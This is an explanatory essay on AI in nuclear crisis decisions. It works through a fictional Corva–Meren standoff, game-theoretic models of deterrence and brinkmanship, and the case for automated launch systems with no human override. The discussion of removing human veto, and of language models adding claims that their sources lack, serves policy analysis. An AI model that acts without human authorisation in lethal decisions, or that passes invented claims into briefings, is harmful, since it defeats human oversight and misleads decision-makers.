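# AI in Crisis Decisions: Deterrence, Signalling and the Credibility of Threats

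## What is a crisis decision loop, and what could AI do in it?

In the study of war, a crisis is a confrontation in which states threaten each other with force while trying to avoid a war. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts one between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, in May 2025. It lasted only days, but Indian airstrikes reached deep into Pakistani territory. In a crisis, each government has to notice what the other is doing, judge what it means and respond, sometimes within minutes. The other government then has to do the same. This cycle is the crisis decision loop, and artificial intelligence could do some of the work at every step.

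Suppose two nuclear states, Corva and Meren, claim the same island, and Corva has just seized it. Meren gives Corva three days to leave and moves missile units towards the coast. Corva replies that it will answer any attack on its mainland with nuclear weapons. On the second night, a Corvan satellite detects three hot plumes above a base where Meren keeps both conventional and nuclear missiles. If the missiles are heading for Corva's capital, they will land in about twelve minutes.

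Meren's ultimatum is an attempt at compellence, which means using a threat to make another side do something or undo something it has done. Corva's reply is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. How well either threat works depends on its credibility, the degree to which the target believes the other side would carry it out. The missile units on the coast are a signal, a statement or action meant to change what another side believes about one's intentions, but Corva can't tell from them whether Meren wants to frighten it or attack it.

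How long Corva's president can safely wait depends on the country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If Corva has nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea, the president can let the missiles land, find out what they were and still hit back, but if every warhead is at two known airfields, waiting may mean losing them all. Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the surer a state is that its forces would survive, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with automation.

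### Six steps in twelve minutes

The decision loop starts with detection. In the United States, highly automated systems already process infrared and radar data on missile launches, writes Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Human operators then interpret the output, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). AI could help classify what the sensors detect. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

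Long expects the risk of a false alarm from AI to be modest compared with that of the existing system. The Texas essay rates the risk higher, because nobody has data from a large number of nuclear attacks to train software on, so developers would have to simulate them. These positions are closer than they look. Past launches have left plenty of data on how a missile appears as it climbs, so a classifier can learn to recognise a missile and perhaps even its type. But Corva's president needs to know whether a nuclear attack has begun, and there is no such data on how the opening of one differs from everything else.

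The second step is to interpret the plumes, which could be from a test, a conventional strike on the island or the start of a nuclear war. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute, sorts decision-support software by whether it organises information, predicts events or recommends action. At this step, AI could summarise intercepted messages and satellite images, and predict what Meren will do next. SIPRI rates prediction highly where physics governs the outcome, as with a missile's point of impact, and poorly where software has to infer intentions from behaviour. Better models may narrow that gap, but opponents will still have reasons to mislead them, and no amount of data can reveal a choice that Meren's leaders haven't made yet.

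With perhaps eight minutes left, Corva's staff list the options. They could telephone Meren, disperse the mobile missile launchers, hit the base with conventional weapons, or launch nuclear missiles before the incoming ones land (launch on warning). Software could add options and rank them. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents that the US military is developing to do something similar for conventional targets. Long thinks AI could be useful for drawing up nuclear options that no existing plan contains, but he warns that options produced that fast could cause trouble for whoever has to choose among them. The ranking matters too, because a president with eight minutes will probably focus on the top two options.

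The president then has to decide. According to SIPRI, one person holds that authority in the United States, Russia and France, while China may require the approval of a collective body. American presidents have a binder for this decision, the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book". Long imagines it changing in stages. First the same pages appear on a tablet, then the tablet gains links to databases, then software works out what the president is trying to ask, and finally the software recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Long calls each change potentially reasonable but thinks each probably adds risk.

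Next, somebody has to transmit the order. American launch orders, called Emergency Action Messages, travel by landline or radio, and AI could find a working route after an attack has cut the usual ones. A language model could also draft messages, including the one to Meren. That message is itself a signal, and its wording may determine how Meren interprets everything else Corva does that night.

In the last step, crews execute the order. If a missile failed on the launcher, software could work out whether another was free to cover its target and what that would leave uncovered. Long puts letting software redesign an attack in this way at the risky end of his scale, even where a president must authorise the software first. A system with still more autonomy would trigger the response itself when sensors indicate an attack, skipping the steps between detection and execution where a person might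 have had doubts. A threat that works this way is an automated threat.

In this story the president disperses the launchers and waits. The missiles turn out to be conventional and hit the airfield on the island. Meanwhile, Meren's satellites have detected Corvan nuclear launchers leaving their garrisons at night, and a duty officer in Meren begins the same decision loop.

Official American doctrine divides the process differently. Shanahan (2025), a former US Air Force general, lists its five functions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Situation monitoring covers detection and interpretation, planning produces the options, decision-making is the choice among them, and force direction covers the order and its execution. Force management is the training, upkeep and supply of the forces. It goes on all year round, and Long considers it the safest place for AI.

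### Deliberate, inadvertent, accidental

Corva and Meren could still reach nuclear war by more than one route. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, if Corva were losing the island, it might fire a single nuclear weapon over the sea to scare Meren into stopping.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the other side sees the act as more serious than intended. Suppose Meren bombs one of Corva's radars to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that Corva also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. Corva concludes that Meren is blinding it before a first strike. According to SIPRI, AI in purely conventional systems can raise nuclear risk because of this kind of entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share equipment.

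SIPRI's definition of accidental escalation covers both unauthorised and mistaken actions. If a fault in Corva's launch software fires a missile, the escalation is accidental because nobody in authority ordered it. A launch that a president orders because of a false alarm also counts, which seems sensible because the president was responding to an attack that never took place.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

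"AI" covers software that goes wrong in very different ways, and arguments about nuclear command often run them together.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as sounding an alarm if two sensors report a launch within a set number of seconds. The program responds to the same inputs in the same way every time, and an engineer can trace why. It fails in cases its programmers did not foresee. Nuclear states have automated parts of their systems since the 1960s, long before machine learning was useful to them. The best-known false alarm of the Cold War came from a Soviet warning system of this older kind in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction.

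Developers train a machine-learning classifier on many examples instead of giving it such a list of rules. It finds patterns that separate one category from another, and often attaches a confidence score to each answer. It fails on inputs unlike its examples, and can do so while reporting 98% confidence. An adversary can also craft inputs to fool it. In Corva's case, a new type of Meren rocket might be enough to cause an error, even if nobody intended to fool the classifier.

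Language models can summarise a hundred reports in seconds, but they can also add a claim that none of the reports contains. Small changes in how an officer words a request may change the answer. SIPRI adds that people tend to overrate software they can talk to so easily. Shanahan judged the models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved fast since then, but their remaining errors are hard to catch because a wrong paragraph about Meren's intentions reads just like a right one, whereas operators can check a false radar track against another radar.

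Corva could easily run all three together. A classifier would label the plumes, a fixed rule would send the alert, and a language model would write the briefing, which is the only output the president would see.

### Who can stop it

Such systems also differ in what a person has to do for them to act. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. A fully automated system acts without human involvement once its condition is met.

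Requiring approval and allowing a veto lead to different outcomes when nobody answers, though they can look alike on an organisation chart. If the line to Corva's president goes dead for five minutes, a system that needs the president's approval does nothing, while one that allows only a veto launches.

Different steps in the same loop can have different degrees of human control. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran a tender for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* required data to be displayed within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two seconds. It asked for alerts that could support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or fully automated work. The tender concerns warning and does not mention nuclear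 launch. But a president could keep full authority over a launch even if no person had checked the alert that prompted it. This is one reason it is hard to say exactly what a promise of human control means. States broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on what that requires.

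### What is in use in 2026

Most of the public information is American, and most of it concerns systems next to nuclear command rather than inside it. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, but that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" for now. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its initial sorting of satellite images. Much American targeting, including nuclear targeting, relies on those images, so AI already plays a part in preparing nuclear plans.

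Accounts seem to conflict on whether AI is entering nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Five months later, participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable took it as given that AI was already in some components. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* was describing AI as beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, with governments understanding little of the risk. Some of the difference may reflect real change over the year, but much of it probably depends on what counts as the command system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and Scharre and Depp mention work on AI for the cybersecurity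 of such networks. Software that hunts for intruders on a nuclear network counts as "AI in nuclear command" only under a broad definition.

Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has publicly listed the integration of AI among the tasks the Pentagon is carrying out alongside nuclear modernisation, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*. But the public does not know which American warning or command components contain machine learning, how often those components err, or whether a president's briefing would disclose that a model had written part of it. Shanahan worries that the decision-makers might not know either.

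Much less is public about the other eight nuclear states. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system, and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. According to Perry World House, governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they have not formally committed to renouncing one.

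### Three disputed effects

If AI spreads through the loop, it might strengthen commitment. Meren may doubt that any Corvan president would start a nuclear war, and it might doubt Corva's threats less if no president had to make that decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. AI might also cause more accidents, since a system that nobody can call off will act on false plumes as readily as on real ones. And it might weaken signals, because when Corva's launchers leave their garrisons, Meren learns something about the president's resolve only if it believes that the president sent them.

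## What makes a threat believable?

Suppose a country called Corva has promised to answer any attack on its mainland with nuclear weapons, and another country, Meren, bombs one Corvan port with conventional weapons and then stops. If Corva's president carried out the threat, enough of Meren's nuclear missiles would survive to destroy Corva's cities. The president would probably rather lose the port. If Meren's government guesses this before it attacks, the threat doesn't protect the port.

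The United States ran into this problem in 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that it would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became the leading theorist of such threats, objected that this policy would force an American president to choose between suicide and surrender (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). If the Soviet Union concluded that the president would rather surrender an ally's territory, it had little reason to believe the threat.

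Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, wrote that almost every threat has a credibility problem, since carrying it out usually harms the threatener too. He listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs out, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). Later theorists developed the first two in the most detail, and the game of chicken is the usual starting point.

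### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the nuclear version, each government can stand firm or yield. If one stands firm and the other yields, the firm side gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both yield, each gets 0. If both stand firm, the result is nuclear war and each gets −100. The table gives Corva's payoff first and Meren's second.

| | Meren yields | Meren stands firm |
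|---|---|---|
| Corva yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Corva stands firm | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Corva should stand firm if it expects Meren to yield, and yield if it expects Meren to stand firm. That gives two stable outcomes, one in which Corva wins and one in which Meren does, and the table gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Call the chance that Meren stands firm q. Standing firm then earns Corva 1 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 1 − 101q, while yielding earns it −q. The two are equal when q is 0.01, so each side stands firm 1% of the time and they collide, on average, once in 10,000 games. Governments don't choose at random, but the 1% is also a threshold for Corva's decision. Corva should yield if it puts the chance that Meren will stand firm above 1%, and stand firm if it puts the chance below that.

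Now suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other is watching. The other driver can now only lose 1 by swerving or lose 100 by crashing, and so swerves. Throwing away the wheel is an example of commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own option of backing down later. The first driver does better because they have fewer options.

Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then kept seeing it in practice during five years of work on the Marshall Plan and on foreign-aid and military negotiations. He developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). For maximum credibility, he wrote, a threat should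 leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out.

Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen, believes there is no spare steering wheel in the car, and still has time to react. If both drivers do it at the same moment, neither can swerve and both die, even though each made a sensible move.

With these payoffs, if Meren believes there is even a 2% chance that Corva can't back down, that should be enough to make Meren yield, so Corva's nuclear threat can work without a perfect commitment. But Meren can use the same tactic against Corva, so neither can tell from the low threshold who will win.

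States can't make it impossible to back down, as a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing away the steering wheel, but Schelling thought they had substitutes. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet army. In his account it worked as a tripwire, since a Soviet attack would kill Americans and an American president could hardly ignore that. Alliance treaties also help commit a country to fight, by staking its reputation on doing so. These commitments are weaker than throwing away the wheel because they only make refusing to fight more damaging, and a president can still refuse even after the soldiers have died.

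### Why states that could settle still fight

In Chicken, each side has only two moves, but governments can usually divide what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with the puzzle of why they would fight instead. War harms both sides, so if two governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they should be able to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement.

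Suppose Corva and Meren dispute a group of islands worth 1 in total. Corva would have a 60% chance of winning a conventional war, the winner would take all the islands, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to Corva and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to Meren. Corva prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5 to war, and Meren prefers any deal that gives Corva less than 0.7, since that leaves Meren more than 0.3. Both sides are therefore better off with any deal that gives Corva between 0.5 and 0.7 than with war. In general, if p is Corva's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are Corva's and Meren's costs of war, this bargaining range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

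The result needs only mild assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. Fearon took the possibility of an indivisible prize seriously but doubted that it explains many wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and two princes could in principle have taken turns. Fearon argues that politics ruled this out, rather than anything about the throne itself.

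That leaves two explanations. One is private information and a reason to lie about it. If Corva thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and Meren thinks its own chance is 70%, Corva will demand at least 0.5 of the islands and Meren at least 0.6, and no deal can satisfy both. Rational governments that disagreed this much should suspect that the other side had information they lacked, and share what they knew. But each would gain by exaggerating its strength, and sometimes telling the truth would give away an advantage. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. It couldn't have convinced the Russians just by telling them that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

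Governments can also misjudge each other's willingness to fight, even when they agree about the military odds. In Fearon's model of this, one state takes part of the prize, roughly as Corva did when it seized the island, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. In this example, Corva still has a 60% chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, but it doesn't know whether war would cost Meren 0.1 or 0.3. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 0.3. If Corva takes 0.7 of the prize, Meren will accept in either case. If Corva takes 0.9, Meren will accept only if its cost is 0.3, and will otherwise fight a war that is worth 0.5 to Corva. Taking 0.9 is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. This is better than a certain 0.7, so a rational Corva takes 0.9 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

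Meren could try to prevent this by announcing that it will fight. But it would make the same announcement if it had more to lose from a war, so Corva learns nothing and takes as much as before. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, but a bluff would have sounded the same. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

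The other explanation for war is a commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side is hiding anything. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it later. Fearon gave the example of two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce.

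The same thing happens to states when striking first is a large advantage. Suppose Corva's chance of winning is 65% if it attacks first and 55% if Meren does. Corva now needs at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to keep it from attacking, and Meren will attack if Corva gets more than 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65. The range of deals that both would keep is half as wide as before. At 75% and 45%, no such deals remain. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but one side or the other would always do better by breaking them. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages are rarely that large, and that they more often make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for agreement. Even so, anything that helps one side find and destroy the other's forces before they can be used, including better sensors, increases the advantage of striking first.

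A shift in power can have a similar effect over a longer period. Suppose the islands yield 1 every year, next year counts for 90% as much as this year, and a war would cost Meren 1. Meren would have an even chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect to come away with 4. If it waits, Corva will demand 80% of the yield every year, the most Meren would then accept without fighting. Even if Corva gave Meren this year's entire yield in return for peace, Meren's total would be only 2.8. So Meren attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not a later attack by Corva.

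All of this changes if the war would be nuclear. If war does each side 100 units of harm instead of 0.1, both sides prefer every possible split of the islands to fighting, including the one that gives Meren nothing. The bargaining range then runs from 0 to 1, so it no longer helps to predict who will get what. The outcome depends instead on which side can convince the other that it won't give way.

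### Tying hands and sinking costs

If a bluffing government can say "we will fight" as easily as a determined one, the determined one has to do something that the bluffing one would not want to do. In the theory, a government can do this in two ways. It can signal by tying hands, which means making it damaging or impossible to back down later, or by sinking costs, which means taking a loss now that it cannot recover whatever happens later.

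Suppose fighting for the island would leave Meren's president 3 worse off than letting it go. Corva knows this, so it doesn't believe the president's threats. The president then promises on television to take the island back. Breaking that promise would lose the president 5 in support and prestige. The promise ties the president's hands, because fighting, with a loss of 3, is now better than backing down.

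Suppose the president instead spends 2 on moving troops to the coast, leaving aside for now any help the troops would be in a war. The 2 is gone whether or not Meren fights, so fighting is still 3 worse than letting the island go, and the president has no new reason to fight. The spending can make the threat more believable only as evidence of intent, if Corva reasons that nobody would have spent that much on an island they didn't intend to fight for.

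The 5 in the television example is an audience cost, a penalty that a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which these costs grow as the confrontation goes on. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. Leaders who never meant to fight have a reason to back down early, while the penalty is still small, so each side learns something about the other from the fact that it hasn't backed down. After long enough, the penalty may be so large that attacking looks better. The model also predicts that the side whose leader faces the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down.

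*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares the two methods directly. In its model, leaders never bluff by using either method and then failing to respond when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war.

The example above suggests why both of these can be true. If Corva gives way, Meren's president loses nothing from the television promise, because the penalty applies only to backing down, but still loses 2 from the troop movement, as in every other outcome. But the promise also turned a president who would have let the island go into one who will fight for it. If Corva turns out to be just as determined, there will be a war that the president originally didn't want, whereas a president who had only moved troops could still have backed down.

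Real signals are harder to sort than this. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising an army has both effects. The government has to pay for it whatever happens, and it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. When he modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible again. Fearon had himself noted that his no-bluffing result was a puzzle, since its logic doesn't seem to operate in all real cases. So when Meren moves missile units to the coast, Corva can't treat the expense as proof that Meren isn't bluffing.

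More seriously, political scientists who searched the crises since 1945 found hardly any clear examples of audience costs. Leaders thought it imprudent to make threats they couldn't back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what a leader had said, and the authoritarian governments being threatened didn't see democratic threats the way the theory assumes. It is also unclear whether democracies have an advantage, since the elites around a dictator can punish a failed bluff too. Reiter argues more broadly that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war.

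A penalty of 5 would still change the president's choice if the president accepted it. But if leaders mostly refuse to accept such penalties, the theory better describes the effect of a binding threat than the threats governments actually make.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling had another answer to the suicide-or-surrender problem, in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A president who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still credibly take steps that might lead to one, such as putting forces on alert close to the enemy's or ordering ships to stop other ships. Each step adds a small chance that events will get out of control. This is brinkmanship, which means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling saw the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a contest of this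 kind, in which the Soviet Union gave in first because the risk had become too great.

A small risk of war can be enough to make a challenger back down. Suppose a challenger wants something worth 1, can walk away with 0, and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the chance of war is r, holding on is worth (1 − r) × 1 − 100 × r, or 1 − 101r. This falls below zero once r passes 1 in 101, just under 1%. A rational challenger should then give up, even though the chance of avoiding war by holding on is still about 99%.

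The defender faces the same war, so it also has a limit. If the prize is worth 3 to the defender, the same calculation gives a limit of 3 in 103, or about 2.9%. A state's resolve is the highest risk it will run to get its way. Here the defender could raise the risk to 2%, which is below its own limit but above the challenger's.

If both sides knew these limits, there would be no crisis, because a challenger that was going to lose would see this and not start one. Crises happen because neither side knows the other's limit and both have a reason to overstate their own. A rational state may therefore run a real risk of a war it doesn't want, because taking the risk can show that it would fight when words can't. Suppose Meren doesn't know whether Corva values the island at 1 or at 3, and Corva does something that carries a 1.5% chance of war. If Corva valued the island at 1, this would leave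 it worse off on average even if Meren gave way immediately afterwards, so Meren can conclude that Corva values it at 3. Fearon cited Barry Nalebuff's 1986 model of brinkmanship and Robert Powell's 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* among the developed versions of this argument.

More dangerous methods of escalation don't always make nuclear war more likely. Nalebuff subtitled his paper "The Neutrality of Escalation", and a simple standoff shows how this neutrality can arise. Suppose two sides are competing for a prize worth 1, and each hour brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war in which both would lose 100. Waiting another hour then carries an expected loss of 0.01, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent has at least a 1% chance of quitting within that hour. In equilibrium, both sides quit at about that rate. Each hour there is roughly a 2% chance that somebody quits and a 0.01% chance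 of war, so about one standoff in 200 ends in war. If each hour becomes twice as dangerous, both sides quit twice as fast. The standoff lasts half as long on average, and the chance that it ends in war is still about one in 200.

This works only if both governments know how dangerous each hour is. If the true risk doubles and neither notices, they keep quitting at the old rate, and about one standoff in 100 ends in war. Danger puts pressure on the opponent only if it is known, so an undiscovered fault in a warning system adds danger without adding pressure. The model is very stylised, with two identical sides that calculate perfectly, but the difference between known and unknown danger doesn't depend much on the details.

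In models of these contests, the size of each side's army has hardly mattered. Robert Powell revised his model in 2015 because this seemed wrong. In some real crises, using more force had improved leaders' chances on the ground but also raised the risk of nuclear war. In the revised model, the challenger chooses how much force to use, and it uses less when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve.

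An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose Meren could try to retake the island, still worth 1, with a small force that has a 40% chance of success and a 0.1% risk of nuclear war. That option is worth about 0.3. A large force would have an 80% chance of success but a 0.6% risk, and would be worth about 0.2, so Meren sends the small one. If both sides' nuclear forces become safer and the risks halve, the small force is worth about 0.35 and the large one about 0.5, so Meren sends the large one. A safer nuclear balance can therefore make a bigger conventional war more attractive. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, and Powell's model gives it a formal basis.

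*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* uses a similar setting, in which neither state would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize, but a conventional war over it might turn nuclear. *Threading the Needle* (2025) looks for threats that rely less on chance. If Meren can retake the island with a limited operation that stays below the level of escalation it wants to avoid, it can threaten to do that. The threat is easier to believe because carrying it out wouldn't be suicidal, though even a limited operation carries some nuclear risk.

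Brinkmanship also needs a source of chance, and this is a weak point that the numbers don't show. Suppose every path to nuclear war ends with a president who has to give the order and would be irrational to give it. Then the risk is zero, the other side can work that out, and the threat fails just as the original one did. Some of the risk can come from accidents and false warnings, and some from predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* attributes another part to leaders' emotions, which can bring chance into a crisis in ways that the rational models don't predict. A frightened or humiliated president might give an order that a calm one never would. But nobody can set that risk at 2%, and it may be highest when the other side thinks it has successfully scared the president. Schelling and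 others described several ways to tie a state's hands, one of which would take the order away from the president altogether and give it to a computer.

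## Does handing the decision to a machine strengthen a commitment?

Corva's president would rather lose a port than start a nuclear war, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a computer would launch even if doing so might be irrational or enormously costly, unless it were programmed to take that into account. They compare automating the launch decision with older ways of tying a leader's hands, such as giving launch authority to junior officers or keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert. With each of these, a person still has to choose to launch, and may refuse.

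People still have to design an automated threat system, switch it on and, if it has an override, leave the override alone. But automation moves the hard choice to before the attack. Once Meren has bombed the port, launching means near-certain ruin for no gain. Switching on the machine beforehand carries only a risk of ruin and may save the port, so a president who would never launch after the attack might still be willing to switch it on.

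### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this idea to its extreme in 1960, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that, for perhaps $10 billion, the United States could bury a device that would destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the country. The computer would set off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. If the computer had no coding errors, this looked like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing the entire Soviet population.

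Kahn also imagined a version for lesser provocations. Washington would publish a "criminal code" of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and a computer that followed world affairs would blow up the world at the first violation.

According to Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his work, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four, but he rejected it for lack of control. He reasoned that any deterrent can fail, and that a failure of this one would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to step in. Reliable human control wouldn't have satisfied him either, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over everyone. He added that some people found building such a machine more provocative than an attack. He had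 once been wary of discussing the idea in case a colonel issued a formal requirement for the device, but everyone seemed to find it unacceptable.

Some of these objections are more about the size of the explosion than about the computer. Corva's machine would only have to launch Corva's ordinary missiles. This makes it closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, which guarantees that two enemies destroy each other. Kahn thought such a machine had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form.

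### What the machine has to do

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes an agent buying a house for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who learns this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A launch computer would be the same kind of agent, but it would strengthen Corva's threat only under four conditions.

An automated threat needs a clear trigger. Schelling thought a threat should attach to visible acts rather than intentions, even if that meant drawing an arbitrary line, such as punishing people for carrying weapons instead of for using them. If the line is vague, both sides will want to agree afterwards that nobody crossed it. For example, "any attack on the mainland" leaves unclear whether malware in a power station counts. But if the line is precise, an opponent knows how far it can go. Four nuclear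 bombs would not have triggered Kahn's computer.

The machine must also have no override that anyone can use in time. Banks fit time locks to their vaults for this reason, and Schelling mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver can't control the alarm and lock.

Execution has to be reliable, so the computer, the launchers and the links between them must all survive an attack. If Meren can disable the threat by cutting a cable, it has a reason to start the war that way.

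Finally, before Meren acts, it has to know that the machine exists and believe that it works as Corva claims. This may be the hardest condition to meet, since Corva can hardly let Meren inspect its launch software.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, doubts that automation is a good way to show resolve. He argues that a convincing threat shows a willingness to suffer, and automated forces "literally have no skin in the game". A target can't tell whether its opponent sent robots because they work best or because the opponent can't bear casualties. This objection fits drones better than doomsday machines, because whoever switches on Corva's computer exposes every Corvan city to retaliation.

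### The price of a believable threat

Suppose the port is worth V to Corva. Without a machine, Meren attacks in a given year with probability q<sub>0</sub>, and Corva lets the port go. Its expected loss for the year is

q<sub>0</sub> · V

With the machine, the chance of an attack falls to q<sub>1</sub>. If Meren attacks anyway, the machine launches with probability r, and the resulting war costs Corva D. If Meren doesn't attack, the machine launches by mistake with probability e. The expected loss is now

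q<sub>1</sub> · [r · D + (1 − r) · V] + (1 − q<sub>1</sub>) · e · D

Let V be 10, D be 10,000 and q<sub>0</sub> be 0.5. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about the machine.

| Launch if attacked (r) | Chance of attack | False launch (e) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 50% | – | 5 |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 500 |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 100 |
| 2% | 5% | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2% | 1% | 0 | 2.1 |
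| 2% | 1% | 0.03% | 5.1 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 12.0 |

If a machine is certain to respond and cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%, Corva is a hundred times worse off, even if the machine never makes a mistake. For Corva to break even, the machine would have to cut the chance to 1 in 2,000, which is a demanding standard for any threat. Schelling listed reasons a threat might fail that have nothing to do with its size: the threatener may have misjudged the other side, the message may not have got through, or the other side may already have committed itself or be unable to comply.

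The machine could instead draw a random number after an attack and launch only 2% of the time. If that still reduces the chance of an attack to 1%, Corva's expected loss is 2.1, which leaves a margin of 2.9 for false launches. Each percentage point of e adds 99 to the expected loss, so the machine reduces the loss overall only if e is below about 0.03%, or one false launch in 3,400 years.

Schelling used a simpler calculation in 1960, and he also found that a threat that might be carried out can be better than one that certainly would be, and that sometimes no threat is worth making. The probability of carrying it out has to be high enough to deter, but low enough to be an acceptable risk if deterrence fails. If Meren would also gain 10 from the port and lose 10,000 in a war, any r above 0.1% should deter it, provided it calculates coolly. With a 1% chance of attack and no false launches,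 Corva is better off making the threat only if r is below about 4.9%.

Randomising also reduces the harm from accidents. Schelling compared an automatic threat to a watchdog that bites more innocent passers-by the readier it is to bite burglars. If the computer makes a random draw with the same odds after a false trigger as after a real one, 98% of false triggers do no harm, and Corva can tolerate a false trigger in about 1.5% of years.

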